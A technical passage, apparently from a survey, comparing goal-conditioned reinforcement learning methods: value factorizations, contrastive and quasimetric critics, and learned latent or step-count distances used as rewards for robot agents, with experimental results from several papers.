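Every route passes through the doorway, so each value is a number for the state multiplied by a number for the goal. Using 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73 for the states, and the same three numbers for the goals, reproduces the table at rank 1. The missing entry is then 0.81 × 0.81, or about 0.66, which is correct. A goal 4 steps beyond the doorway has no column in the table, but the goal network might predict about 0.66 for it from its position, which would make its column 0.59, 0.53 and 0.48.

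Larger worlds need longer vectors. In a two-room grid world, this two-stage method learned about ten times faster than training the networks directly on the values. Schaul and colleagues report a speedup of 10 to 100 times in their conference slides.

### How far the values generalize

Most of the experiments used two small worlds. One is a grid of four connected rooms. The other, Lava World, has deadly lava squares and doors that teleport the agent to the next room, and the agent sees only the room it is in. Schaul and colleagues measured both the error of the predicted values and the *policy quality*, which is the return an agent earns by acting on those values, scaled so that a random policy scores 0% and an optimal one 100%.

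In Lava World, a network trained on a random half of the possible goals produced useful policies for the other half. An agent that started from such a network needed about 1,000 samples to do well on the new goals, compared with 100,000 from scratch.

A harder test in the four-room grid used training goals from only three of the rooms. For goals in the fourth room, policy quality was 24% ± 8%, clearly better than acting at random but far from optimal. This transfer was possible because the training data included states in the fourth room and the state and goal networks shared their early layers, so what the state network learned about that room could help the goal network.

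"Universal Value Function Approximators" also tests the method on the video game Ms Pacman, with each pellet on the screen as a separate goal. The researchers first trained 150 value functions from the screen image, one per pellet. A UVFA that learned from only 29 of these produced value maps for five other pellets that resembled the maps learned directly. This is weaker evidence than the grid results, because the paper gives no policy scores for Ms Pacman and reports only that preliminary tests were decent.

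In all these experiments, the UVFA learned from values that were already available. Learning from rewards alone, with Q-learning, was prone to instability. To make it more stable, they replaced the inner product with

$$Q(s,a,g) = \gamma^{\lVert x_{s,a} - z_g \rVert}$$

where $x_{s,a}$ is a vector for the state and action together. This keeps every estimate between 0 and 1, the range of possible returns. The resulting policies in Lava World weren't perfect, but they generalized well once training covered about a quarter of the state-goal pairs.

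### Good policies from inaccurate values

In the four-room grid, policy quality reached the optimum at a low rank, but the value error kept falling as rank increased. The reason is easier to see in a ring of eight rooms with two-way doors throughout. An exact factorization of its value table needs vectors of eight numbers. The best approximation with three numbers per vector gives each pair of rooms a value of $0.817 + 0.146 \cos(45° \times \text{steps})$.

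| Steps to the goal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.729 | 0.656 |
| Value at rank 3 | 0.963 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.713 | 0.670 |
| Steps implied by the rank-3 value | 0.36 | 0.79 | 1.92 | 3.21 | 3.80 |

The rank-3 values fall with every step away from the goal, so an agent that always moves to the neighboring room with the higher value takes a shortest path. Its policy quality is already perfect, so adding five more numbers to each vector would only reduce the value error.

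However, the rank-3 table measures distance poorly. An agent standing in the goal appears to be a third of a step away from it. The last step before the goal appears to be 0.43 steps long, and the step from three steps away to two appears to be 1.29 steps long. These errors don't affect the policy, which needs only the order of neighboring rooms, but a reward computed from the table would have the same errors in its zero point and scale. An agent's reliability in reaching its goals is therefore weak evidence that its embedding measures progress accurately.

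Distances between the goal vectors themselves are even less reliable, because they can change without changing any of the inner products that give the values. The same is true of the dual representations of Park and colleagues.

### A distance that estimates value

Schaul and colleagues use the formula $\gamma^{\lVert x_{s,a} - z_g \rVert}$ to predict return, although it closely resembles a latent-distance reward, which also depends on the distance between two learned vectors. The return it predicts comes from a reward of 1 if the agent enters the goal state and 0 otherwise. Their training code computes this reward from the states themselves, not from the embeddings.

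Q-learning can correct a wrong prediction. Suppose the embedding puts the start of the nine-cell corridor at distance 1 from the goal, although the true number of steps is 8, and all other distances are right. The estimated value of the start is then 0.9 instead of 0.43, so the agent's best plan appears to be bumping into the wall and staying where it is. For that action, Q-learning updates the estimate to the reward of 0 plus the discount of 0.9 times the estimated value of 0.9, which is 0.81. The next update lowers it to 0.73. After seven full updates in total, it reaches 0.43, the true value of walking to the goal.

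If the same embedding distance set the reward, the agent would receive a penalty of only 1 per step for standing at the start. Q-learning would correctly learn the value of standing there under this reward, but it cannot detect that the reward is wrong, because no part of the training compares the reward with the goal state.

### Contrastive critics

Later methods learn values as relations between vectors in other ways. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) trains a critic to match a state and action with the states that follow. For a recorded state and action, a positive example is a later state from the same episode, with states closer in time more likely to be chosen. A negative example is a future state from some other point in the data. The critic's score $f(s,a,g)$ is the inner product of a vector for the state and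 action and a vector for the future state. Training raises the score for positive examples and lowers it for negative ones.

They prove that the ideal score is

$$f^*(s,a,g) = \log \frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{p(g)}$$

where $p(g \mid s,a)$ is the probability of drawing $g$ from the future of $s$ and $a$, and $p(g)$ is its probability across all the data. If the goal makes up 1% of future states overall, but 4% after one action and 2% after another, the two scores are 1.39 and 0.69. The policy learns to prefer the first action. Since $p(g)$ is the same for both, it doesn't affect the choice.

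The numerator $p(g \mid s,a)$ is the action value for a reward equal to $1 - \gamma$ times the probability of being in the goal state at the next step. This reward is defined without the embedding. The algorithm never computes it, but it determines what the critic estimates.

This value describes the policy that collected the data, averaged over the goals it was pursuing. A high score therefore means that the agent tended to end up at $g$ after this action, whether or not $g$ was its goal. Alternating between training the policy on these scores and collecting new data can improve it. The proof of improvement requires discarding episodes whose probability would have been very different if the agent had been pursuing the goal it reached. In experiments, this filter could hurt performance, so the main version leaves it out.

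The method was the only one tested that solved a task in which a robot arm has to move an object from one bin to another, given numerical state observations. Given images instead, it succeeded less than half the time on that task and on a pushing task, but the alternatives made no progress on either. It also beat all the alternatives on five of six offline maze tasks with a four-legged robot.

### Quasimetric critics

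The data-collecting policy may be a bad one, and then its values are a bad guide to the shortest path. Wang and colleagues aim directly for the optimal values with a critic $d$ that is a quasimetric, a distance that can differ by direction. If every step costs 1, the training problem is

$$\max_d \; \mathbb{E}\big[ d(s,g) \big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(s,s') \le 1 \text{ for every recorded move}$$

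They compare it to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains, where the shortest chain limits how far apart the objects can get. In the corridor, the eight moves cap the distance from start to goal at 8 by the triangle inequality, and the maximization raises the distance to that cap. A recorded detour of 20 steps sets a looser cap, so it has no effect. They prove that with enough data and a free choice among all quasimetrics, the result is exactly the optimal cost of reaching each goal.

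Wang and colleagues compared their quasimetric critic with contrastive learning on MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill, using data from a random policy. The contrastive critic's values mostly resembled the random policy's and lacked the sharp boundaries of the optimal values. On nine goals, where a planner with full knowledge scores 100, the quasimetric critic scored 86, the same objective with a symmetric distance scored 73, and the contrastive critic scored 54, though the contrastive results varied widely between runs. When the only goal was the top of the hill, the symmetric version did as well as the quasimetric one, so testing that goal alone would not have revealed the weakness of the symmetric distance.

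The method assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes. Suppose pulling a lever sends the agent to the goal once in a hundred tries. A single successful pull in the data caps the distance at 1, as if the agent could choose that outcome. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025) address this by combining the two approaches in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*. They train a quasimetric with a contrastive objective, which initially gives distances for the policy that collected the data, and add two constraints.

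One constraint sets the distance from a state to the same state paired with any action to zero. By the triangle inequality, the distance from the state to a goal then can't exceed the distance after any of its actions, including the best one. The other makes the value before each move match the discounted average value after it, which accounts for luck. They prove that, with data covering all states and actions, these constraints lead to the optimal distance

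$$d^*\big((s,a),g\big) = \log V^*(g,g) - \log Q^*(s,a,g)$$

In a deterministic world, this is the number of steps multiplied by $\log(1/\gamma)$, or about 0.105 per step for $\gamma = 0.9$. With random outcomes, it depends on both how likely the agent is to reach the goal and how long it takes.

In an *OGBench* maze with random teleporters, their method succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 20% for the contrastive method and 2% for Wang and colleagues' method. In a second teleporter maze, it beat both again with 29%, but a simpler method that learns values by regression reached 44%. On the largest humanoid maze, it succeeded only 6% of the time when it had to combine short recorded walks into long ones.

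### The methods in 2026

Long distances have since become much less of an obstacle. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* updates a quasimetric critic over many recorded steps at once. This raised success on that humanoid maze to 26.5%, compared with 0% for the same method using only one-step updates. It also let a real robot arm place up to four objects in sequence, although the recordings showed only one placement at a time.

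Other work changes the limits on how fast the distance may vary. *Goal Reaching with Eikonal-Constrained Hierarchical Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) constrains the distance's rate of change directly and splits both the policy and the value function into levels. Yamada and colleagues estimate from data which movements an agent can make over several steps and where the walls are, then use these estimates to constrain the distance. Their October 2026 comparison includes GAS, a method that connects recorded states into a graph. The table gives success rates in percent for mazes where the data contain only short walks.

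| Maze | Contrastive | Wang and colleagues | Eikonal-constrained | GAS | Yamada and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, large | 7 | 13 | 81 | 92 | 89 |
| Four-legged robot, giant | 0 | 0 | 41 | 72 | 67 |
| Humanoid, large | 6 | 3 | 63 | 82 | 89 |
| Humanoid, giant | 0 | 0 | 66 | 83 | 79 |

Better distances probably explain only part of the progress. Yamada and colleagues also use a two-level policy, and their critic takes as input only the coordinates they selected as relevant to the goal. The upper level gives the lower one a nearby position to reach, as plain coordinates rather than a learned vector. Their values are still based on a reward of −1 for every step outside the goal state. So one of the strongest quasimetric methods uses learned vectors inside its critic, but not to compute the reward or direct the lower level.

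Contrastive critics have improved with size when the agent can collect its own data. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026) reports that these critics work with networks of 64 layers but still struggle over long distances. The paper attributes this partly to the contrastive objective, which spreads states evenly over the embedding space and so pushes similar states apart. The paper's own critic predicts the step at which the agent will reach the goal. It matched the contrastive critic on manipulation tasks, and on stable, long-distance walking tasks its agents spent two to eight times as long at the goal.

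An early form of this critic estimated only the time to first arrival, and humanoids trained with it lunged at the goal and fell over. More accurate estimates would not have helped, because the critic was estimating the wrong quantity. Requiring the agent to stay at the goal for several steps in a row helped fix the problem.

A value function can produce a good goal embedding without being the best one for training a policy. Park and colleagues tried training the policy directly on the value function that produced their dual representation. On five of six tasks, the policy did better when they gave it the embedding and trained it with a separate value network. In a task with everyday objects, success was 71% with the separate network and 50% without. They suggest that an inner product is flexible enough to describe goals but less suited to the fine detail needed to control a robot. The exception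 was a large maze, where success was 28% with the separate network and 58% without.

### Reusing a value estimate as a reward

These critics give every state a graded score, but even a perfect value function can fail as a reward for training another agent, because a value is already a sum of future rewards. Like the reward of 10 minus the number of steps left, it can give the agent more total reward for waiting next to the goal than for finishing. Adding the value as a shaping potential avoids this problem, but it requires another reward to shape.

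A learned value also depends on the policy it describes. Suppose state A is two steps from the goal, but three of the four moves at each step lead into deadly lava. State B is four steps away in a chute where every move leads forward. A random policy gets from A to the goal once in 16 attempts, so the value of A under that policy is 0.81/16, or about 0.05, compared with 0.66 for B. For a competent agent, A is better, with a value of 0.81. A reward based on the random policy's values would still favor B, penalizing the new agent for choosing A because the random policy usually fails from there. If the critic keeps learning as the policy improves, the reward will also change during training.

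A contrastive critic may score another state higher than the goal. If every recorded walk goes from a cell A straight through the goal and never returns to it, then the goal lies in the future of A but not in its own future. The ideal critic gives A a high score and the goal the lowest possible one, so using this score as a reward would keep the agent just short of the goal. With a quasimetric critic, no state can score higher than the goal.

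Some systems train a contrastive model to score how well a scene matches a written instruction, and use that score as a reward. Wang and colleagues point out that such a model may be sensitive to its training data, and that it estimates a ratio of probabilities rather than the optimal cost of reaching the goal.

Errors in a value estimate also do harm in its ordinary role, because the policy is trained to choose actions with high estimates. But an agent that learns online will soon visit an overrated state, fail the goal check, and lower its estimate of that state. If the estimate is the reward, the agent receives a high reward for reaching the state and learns to return. The difference is smaller offline, because a critic that learns from fixed data never gets the new experience that would correct it.

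## Experiments that change only the reward

Experimenters can test how much an embedding's distances matter by training several agents that differ only in their reward. All the agents get the same goal input, so it can't be the reason one does worse than another. Some experiments train a separate policy for each goal, which needs no goal input. The experimenter scores the agents by measuring where the robot and the objects ended up. The rewards themselves can't serve as the score, partly because they have different scales.

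### RIG: one autoencoder for every job

Nair and colleagues ran an experiment that changed only the reward in Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals (RIG), the system their paper introduced. RIG learns from camera images alone and uses a single variational autoencoder throughout.

1. A robot arm moves at random while a camera records it. In simulation, a simple reaching task needed 100 images, and the other tasks used 10,000.
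2. The autoencoder trains on these images. For each image $s$, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for every entry of the code, and the decoder rebuilds the image from a code drawn from that distribution. A penalty keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, so that a randomly drawn code usually corresponds to a plausible scene. The mean serves as the embedding $e(s)$.
3. At the start of each episode, RIG draws a code $z_g$ from a normal distribution fitted to the codes of the recorded images. This is the imagined goal, and the policy receives it together with $e(s)$.
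4. RIG trains an action-value function and a policy on stored transitions. It relabels many of them with new goals and computes the reward $-\lVert e(s') - z_g \rVert$ each time.
5. Every so often, the autoencoder trains further on images that the improving policy has collected.

After training, a person supplies a photograph of the desired scene, the encoder turns it into $z_g$, and the policy tries to reach it. The robot never learns the true position of any object.

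To compare rewards, Nair and colleagues kept all of this and changed only the formula in step 4. One alternative, which they call log probability, divides each entry's difference by the encoder's standard deviation for that entry before measuring the length. The other is the mean squared error between the pixels of the current image and those of the goal image. An imagined goal has no photograph, so the decoder had to generate an image of it, which made the pixel reward depend on the autoencoder too.

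In a simulated task where the arm pushes a small puck, a policy rewarded by plain latent distance did much better than one rewarded by log probability and learned faster than one rewarded by pixel error. Across three simulated tasks, latent distance matched or beat both other rewards. Latent distance and log probability use the same codes and are both zero when the codes match, so only their weighting of the entries can explain the gap. With the policy's goal input unchanged, the same embedding gave a good or a bad reward depending on how the training code measured distance in it.

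Nair and colleagues suspect that the encoder's variances were sometimes very small, which made the log-probability reward extremely large and learning harder. If the standard deviation is 0.1 for one entry and 1 for another, a difference of 1 counts as 10 in the first entry and as 1 in the second. The variances also differ from image to image, so an agent could reduce its penalty by moving to a scene with larger variances, without getting any closer to the goal.

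The comparison lacks a reward based on true positions. A reviewer of the paper by Nair and colleagues asked for one, along with a plot of how closely the latent reward tracks it. Adding such a reward would have required other changes, because an imagined goal is only a vector, with no true position to measure from. The paper includes an "oracle" agent, but it uses true positions both as input and to compute the reward. RIG came close to the oracle overall and beat it when there were two pucks to push. Nair and colleagues think RIG won there because the oracle's reward had local minima, situations where every small movement lowers the reward although the agent hasn't reached the goal.

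A second experiment changed only the relabelling. On the puck task, the agent learned much better with relabelled goals than without, whether the new goals came from later in the same episode or from the autoencoder. Taking half from each source worked best by a large margin.

RIG also worked on a real robot arm. It learned to reach in about an hour, or 10,000 samples, and to push a puck in about 25,000 samples. Over 15 test runs, the puck ended up 4.5 cm from its target on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5 cm, compared with 14.9 cm and 5.4 cm for the baseline. Unlike RIG, the baseline gave its policy images directly, used pixel error as its reward, and relabelled with goals only from the agent's own episodes. Because of these three differences, the 10 cm gap doesn't show how much the latent reward contributed.

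### When true distance fails as a reward

If distance between codes can train a robot to push a puck, true distance should presumably do at least as well. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that it can fail completely. They trained a simulated arm to push a box, to slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, and to lift a box to a point in the air. With a reward of −1 until the object was within tolerance of its target, and with relabelling in hindsight, the agent solved all three tasks almost perfectly. They then replaced the reward with

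$$r = \lambda \lvert g - s_{\text{object}} \rvert^p - \lvert g - s'_{\text{object}} \rvert^p$$

where $s_{\text{object}}$ and $s'_{\text{object}}$ are the object's positions before and after the step. With $\lambda = 0$, this is minus the remaining distance, raised to the power $p$. With $\lambda = 1$, it is the progress made in that step. No version solved any of the three tasks, with or without relabelling. Rescaling the distances, clipping large ones and adding a reward for moving the gripper towards the object didn't help either.

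The two settings of $\lambda$ are more alike than they look. If $\Phi$ stands for minus the distance to the power $p$, the progress reward is

$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s') + \big[\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big]$$

The part in square brackets is a kind of shaping term that leaves the best policies unchanged. The rest is the distance reward multiplied by a constant. Both settings therefore define the same task if episodes never end. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried that task in two forms without success.

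They offer two explanations. The first is that a distance reward differs from the success test, which checks whether the object ends within some radius of the target (7 cm in the pushing task). Suppose one policy always leaves the box 8 cm from the target, while another leaves it 2 cm away half the time and 14 cm away the other half. The average squared distance is 64 cm² for the first policy and 100 cm² for the second, so the first gets the higher reward even though it never succeeds and the second succeeds half the time.

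The other explanation is that a distance reward penalizes clumsy attempts and so discourages exploration. Suppose the box is 20 cm from its target and an untrained agent's push moves it 10 cm in a random direction. The squared distance is 400 cm² if the agent leaves the box alone, but 500 cm² on average if it pushes. With the binary reward, the agent would receive −1 in either case, so pushing would not lower its reward. In some of their runs with a distance reward, the agent did learn not to touch the box.

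RIG's reward is also a distance, and it probably worked partly because of how RIG chooses new goals for relabelling. In an appendix, Nair and colleagues return to the same family of simulated tasks, with true positions instead of images. With a distance reward, taking new goals only from later in the same episode often failed. When half the goals came from the whole range of possible targets, the distance reward worked reasonably well, though the binary reward was still the best on all three tasks. Same-episode goals probably failed because the box doesn't move when the arm misses it, so relabelling with the box's later positions gives a reward of zero at every step, whatever the arm does. With goals from elsewhere on the table, the agent gets a negative reward for leaving the box in the wrong place.

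Other differences may also have helped RIG. Nair and colleagues score it by average final distance, which matches a distance reward more closely than success rate does. RIG's images include the arm, so the reward changes as soon as the arm moves, whereas the object's distance stays constant until contact. RIG also used a newer learning algorithm. No experiment separates these factors. The failure of true distance does show, however, that a reward can be bad to learn from even if it is zero at the goal and correct about every position.

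### Distances dominated by the robot's own body

Including the arm in the distance can also backfire. *Unsupervised Visuomotor Control through Distributional Planning Networks* (2019) compares four distances between images as rewards, using the same learning algorithm for each and a separate policy for each goal. One is pixel error, and another comes from a variational autoencoder, as in RIG. A third comes from an inverse model, a network that predicts which actions led from one image to another.

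The paper's own distance comes from a network that learns to plan. The network encodes the current image and the goal image, then searches for actions whose predicted final code matches the goal's code. Training adjusts the encoder so that these actions match those in the recording. The experiment then uses only the encoder, to compute the reward. All three learned distances come from training on the same recordings of random movement.

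When an arm only had to reach a colored block, all three distances worked, although the planning-based one was the most accurate. When a gripper had to arrange a rope of seven beads into a given shape, the planning-based reward left the beads about 0.05 cm from their targets on average, while the other three rewards failed to train a useful policy. The policy's input was the gripper's position and velocity in every case. The autoencoder and inverse-model distances fell to about zero once the gripper reached its place in the goal image, even though it hadn't touched the rope, so an agent trained on either had almost nothing left to gain by moving the rope.

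A real robot had to push a stuffed animal across a table. It succeeded when trained with the planning-based reward, but with the inverse-model reward it got the toy to the middle of the table at best. The inverse-model distance to the goal was already small at the start, so doing nothing earned a high reward. This evidence is more limited because it comes from three test runs per policy. The experimenters also chose which version of each policy to test by its score on its own learned reward, so a faulty reward could harm both training and selection.

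Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models*, found that the best distance to use as a reward depends on the task. Their agent, Latent Explorer Achiever (LEXA), learns a world model, a network that predicts how its codes for camera images will change when the robot acts. An explorer policy looks for situations where the model is still uncertain. An achiever policy practices reaching images the agent has already seen, training on sequences generated by the world model. The paper compares two rewards for the achiever while giving it the same kind of goal embedding. The first is the cosine similarity between the codes for the current state and the goal, which is highest when the codes point in the same direction. The second is the negative of a learned estimate of the number of steps between the current image and the goal image.

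| Test domain | Success with cosine reward (%) | Success with step-count reward (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen with several objects | 6.0 | 37.5 |
| Two blocks and two bins | 45.8 | 69.4 |
| Four-legged robot, body poses | 56.1 | 31.4 |
| Two-legged walker, body poses | 73.1 | 36.7 |

The step-count reward was six times as successful as the cosine reward in the kitchen, but only half as successful with the walker's poses. Mendonca and colleagues explain the kitchen result by noting that cosine distance compares the codes as a whole, and the robot's own pose accounts for much of the difference between them. Suppose that moving the arm into place removes 80% of the difference between two codes and takes 5 steps, while moving a kettle removes the other 20% and takes 40 steps. The agent can then earn most of the cosine reward by posing its arm and ignoring the kettle, whereas the step-count reward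 depends mostly on the kettle, which accounts for 40 of the 45 steps.

The pose tasks have no objects, so the agent only has to match the robot's body to the goal, and cosine distance already roughly measures that match. The step-count estimate has to be learned from scratch, which Mendonca and colleagues say slows training. Their success test for poses may also contribute, because it uses the joint that is farthest off. An agent can correct a slightly misplaced joint in a step or two, so a reward that counts steps would barely penalize the error.

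### Learning a distance from step counts

LEXA's second reward follows the method of Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*. They take pairs of states from the same episode, $s_i$ and a later $s_j$, and train a network $d$ to predict how many steps lie between them by minimizing

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(d(s_i, s_j) - (j - i)\big)^2$$

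They then use $-d(s, g)$ as the reward, improve the policy, record new episodes with it, and retrain the distance. With this method, a real robot hand learned from camera images in eight hours to turn a valve 180 degrees. The only human input was to pick, ten times, which of several final scenes looked closest to the desired one. The training needed about as much experience as training with a carefully hand-tuned reward.

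Squared error makes the network predict an average. If the data contain one 8-step walk and one 20-step walk between two states, the best prediction is 14, although 8 steps are evidently enough. Steccanella and Jonsson change the loss to bring the prediction closer to the length of the shortest walk. They divide each squared error by the square of the recorded number of steps, and double it if the predicted distance exceeds that number. For the same two walks, the best prediction is then about 8.9.

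The average also leaves out failures, because a pair of states enters the training data only if the agent reached the second one. Hartikainen and colleagues give the example of a goal with two routes. The short route has one state in between, from which the agent reaches the goal with probability $p$ and otherwise gets stuck forever. The long route has two states in between and always works. The learned distance from the starting state to the goal is 2 by the short route and 3 by the long one, whatever $p$ is. An agent that always moves to the state with the smallest distance would take the short route even if that route failed 99% of the time.

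This is why they use the distance as a reward instead of simply having the agent follow it. An agent that gets stuck is then penalized for its distance from the goal at every step until the episode ends. In a 10-step episode, the total penalty for the long route is 2 + 1 = 3. With $p = 0.5$, the average penalty for the short route is 1 plus 4.5 times the distance from the dead end to the goal. The long route is therefore better if that distance is above 0.44. But no episode leads from the dead end to the goal, so the network has no data on this distance and its output could be anything. LEXA fills such gaps by drawing the two states from different sequences in a tenth of its training pairs and labelling these pairs with the maximum distance. Without them, it learned more slowly.

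Hartikainen and colleagues also found that minimizing the summed distance worked better than following the distance directly in simulations where nothing was random. They write that they don't fully understand why.

Another way to build time into an embedding is to align several recordings of the same task. *Wish You Were Here* (Davchev, Sushkov and colleagues, 2021) aligns successful demonstrations of tasks such as plugging in an audio jack. Training matches a moment in one demonstration to the moment with the nearest embedding in another, then matches that moment back to the first demonstration. The encoder is penalized if the second match doesn't return to the original moment. As a result, moments at the same stage of the task get similar embeddings.

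The system uses these codes to check whether the agent has reached a relabelled goal. For the original task, it rewards the agent only for real success, because a plug can be very close to its final position and still not be in the socket. The policy also receives the codes as input, so the system's results can't show how well the codes work as a reward.

### Rewards from videos of people

Recording enough robot experience to learn a distance is expensive. *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training* (Ma, Sodhani et al., 2022) introduces VIP, a method that learns a distance from Ego4D, a large collection of videos of people doing everyday activities, and then uses it for robots without training it further.

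Videos don't record actions in a form that a robot could copy, so a policy can't be trained on them directly. Ma and colleagues start with the problem of training a goal-conditioned policy for the people in the videos, with a reward of 0 at the goal and −1 elsewhere. They then convert it into its *dual*, a related optimization problem in which the unknown is a value function instead of a policy. If actions have deterministic outcomes, the dual contains no actions, only pairs of consecutive frames.

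Their last step is to set the value equal to minus the distance between two codes, so that no separate value network is needed. For a clip that starts with frame $o_0$ and ends with the goal frame $g$, let $D(o) = \lVert \phi(o) - \phi(g) \rVert$ be a frame's distance from the goal under the encoder $\phi$. The loss then amounts to

$$(1-\gamma)\,D(o_0) + \log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp\big(1 + \gamma D(o') - D(o)\big)\big]$$

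where $o$ and $o'$ are consecutive frames. The first term pulls the first frame towards the goal. The second grows when a frame's distance is less than one step plus the discounted distance of the next frame, so it pushes earlier frames away. If $D(o) = 1 + \gamma D(o')$ for every frame, the distances are discounted step counts. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a frame 8 steps before the end is 5.7 from the goal, and a frame 16 steps before it is 8.1. The order is right, but long distances are compressed.

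In a small test on demonstrations of a single task, this distance fell smoothly towards the end of the clip. A common alternative, which pulls neighboring frames together and pushes distant ones apart, produced a distance with many local minima, where an agent guided by it could get stuck.

For robot tasks, Ma and colleagues use the decrease in distance at each step as the reward, which they justify with the same decomposition that links the two settings of $\lambda$ above. One of their tests isolates the reward unusually well because it has no policy for the embedding to direct. It instead uses a trajectory optimizer, which tries many action sequences and keeps those that score well. With VIP's reward, the optimizer solved about 30% of the simulated tasks, and VIP was the only embedding to make real progress on the harder ones.

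When the optimizer searched more thoroughly, success with VIP rose to about 45%, but it fell with the other embeddings because the optimizer found more ways to get a high reward without doing the task. Comparing two search budgets is therefore a useful test of a reward, since a more thorough search makes the results of a faulty reward worse. The other embeddings came from some of the strongest image encoders of the time, which described scenes well and worked well for a policy's input but measured progress poorly.

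In a separate test with reinforcement learning, VIP succeeded on 40% of tasks, again well ahead of the alternatives. The encoder both represented the scene for the policy and provided the reward, so this result can't be credited to the reward alone.

### Dependence on whoever gathered the data

A learned step count reflects how long the behavior in the training data took, which may differ from how long the agent needs. VIP learns from videos of people, and a movement that takes a human hand half a second may take a robot gripper much longer or be impossible for it. Hartikainen and colleagues estimate distance under the agent's current policy, so they have to train on recent episodes. Mendonca and colleagues argue that this dependence corrects itself, because the estimates approach the smallest number of steps as the policy improves. But early in training, when the agent most needs guidance,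 the estimates describe an incompetent policy.

Short episodes can also make the learned distances too small. Suppose that half of the time an agent takes 5 steps to get from one state to another, and the other half it takes 15, so the average is 10. If episodes last only 10 steps, the recordings contain none of the slow trips, and the network learns a distance of 5. Hartikainen and colleagues acknowledge this bias towards zero, but say that it wasn't a major problem in practice because it is smaller for short distances.

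Some distances are missing because the data doesn't include the relevant states. In MountainCar, for example, random actions leave the car near the bottom of the hill. To learn distances to the top, Steccanella and Jonsson had to use recordings from agents that were learning the task by ordinary reinforcement learning. The learned distance could guide a new agent, but only after those earlier agents had explored the hill.

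Venkattaramanujam and colleagues tested how much harm a changing distance does. In an existing method that rewards an agent for coming within a set distance of its goal, they replaced the straight-line distance with a learned one. When goals were positions on a map, agents trained with the learned distance reached about as many goals, judged by true position, as agents trained with the straight-line distance. The expanding ε-sphere did appear in a maze. Learning the distance from random movements largely prevented it but made little difference to how many goals the agents reached.

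The drift therefore did little harm to the policy in these tasks, but it would have inflated the results of any evaluation that used the learned distance.

All these comparisons date from 2017 to 2022. Their step-count rewards are mostly averages or symmetric distances, and none uses the quasimetric training that Wang and colleagues later showed can recover shortest paths in both directions. LEXA's 37.5% in the kitchen therefore reflects an early kind of temporal distance.

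### What else changes with the reward

When an agent gathers its own data, its reward also affects where it goes and therefore what it learns from. A reward that ranks every state correctly can produce a worse agent than a less accurate reward that happens to make the agent touch the box early on. The experiment then shows which reward trained the better agent under those conditions, but not which one measured progress more accurately.

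LEXA's results show how large the effect of exploration can be. Mendonca and colleagues tested their own implementation of the method of Hartikainen and colleagues, which uses a step-count reward but has no separate explorer. This method never succeeded in the kitchen, whereas LEXA succeeded 37.5% of the time with a step-count reward and 6% with the cosine reward. With blocks and bins, the method without an explorer succeeded 35% of the time, less than LEXA with either reward. The two systems differ in other ways, but Mendonca and colleagues attribute most of the gap to poor exploration.

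Changing the reward may also change the goal input during training. RIG keeps training its encoder on images that the policy collects, so a different reward leads to different images and eventually to a different embedding. The same can happen in LEXA, where the achiever gathers half of the real experience used to train the world model. In both cases, the agents start with the same kind of goal input, but their goal vectors can become different as they train.

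A reward's scale can also affect the result. The rope experiment used soft actor-critic, an algorithm that gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions varied. Multiplying the reward by ten makes that bonus smaller relative to the reward, without changing the ranking of states. The experiment used the algorithm's default settings with all four rewards, so some of the differences in final performance could come from scale.

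Comparing rewards on the same recorded movements avoids most of these problems. For the rope task, the experimenters recorded agents trained on each of the four rewards and computed all four distances along every recording. On the same recordings, the autoencoder and inverse-model distances dropped to almost zero while the rope lay untouched, but the planning-based distance did not. Exploration cannot explain that difference because the data were identical, and scale cannot explain it because a distance of nearly zero means that the codes match.

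## Experiments that change only the goal input

These experiments keep the reward fixed and vary only the goal embedding given to the agent. The reward depends only on whether the agent has reached the goal, and is usually −1 for each step until it does. The training code computes it from the states rather than their embeddings, so an embedding with misleading distances can't corrupt it. If one agent does better than another, its embedding made the goal easier to act on or made values easier to estimate, since the value network usually receives the same embedding as the policy.

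### Six goal codes on one benchmark

Park and colleagues made this comparison on 13 *OGBench* tasks in which the agent observes the state as a list of numbers. In eight, a simulated body must get through a maze or dribble a ball. In the other five, a robot arm moves cubes, rearranges everyday objects or solves button puzzles. Every goal is a complete state, so for a four-legged robot in a maze it includes the robot's posture as well as its position.

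Their agent learns from recorded data in two stages:

1. The state encoder $\psi$ and the goal encoder $\varphi$ learn the dual representation described earlier.
2. An existing offline algorithm trains a policy that receives $\varphi(g)$ in place of the goal.

The second stage uses $\varphi(g)$ as an input, but a *stop-gradient* prevents its training from changing $\varphi$. Without the stop-gradient, training the policy could improve a poor code, and the comparison would partly measure how well each code adapts.

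Park and colleagues used three algorithms for the second stage. GCIVL learns a value function from the −1 reward. It penalizes underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates, which pulls the values towards the better outcomes in the data. Its policy imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that raised the value. CRL is the contrastive method of Eysenbach and colleagues with an added penalty for departing from the recorded actions. GCFBC only imitates the recorded actions, treating states that came later in an episode as the goals of its earlier actions.

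The experiments compared the dual code with raw goals and four other learned codes. VIB adds noise to its code to limit how much information it carries. VIP is the distance-based method that Ma and colleagues applied to videos of people. TRA, from *Temporal Representation Alignment* (2025), learns its code contrastively, and BYOL-γ learns by predicting the codes of later states. The table gives the average success rate over the 13 tasks, in percent.

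| Goal code | GCIVL | CRL | GCFBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw goal | 34 | 33 | 20 |
| VIB | 35 | 3 | 12 |
| VIP | 9 | 30 | 14 |
| TRA | 15 | 28 | 23 |
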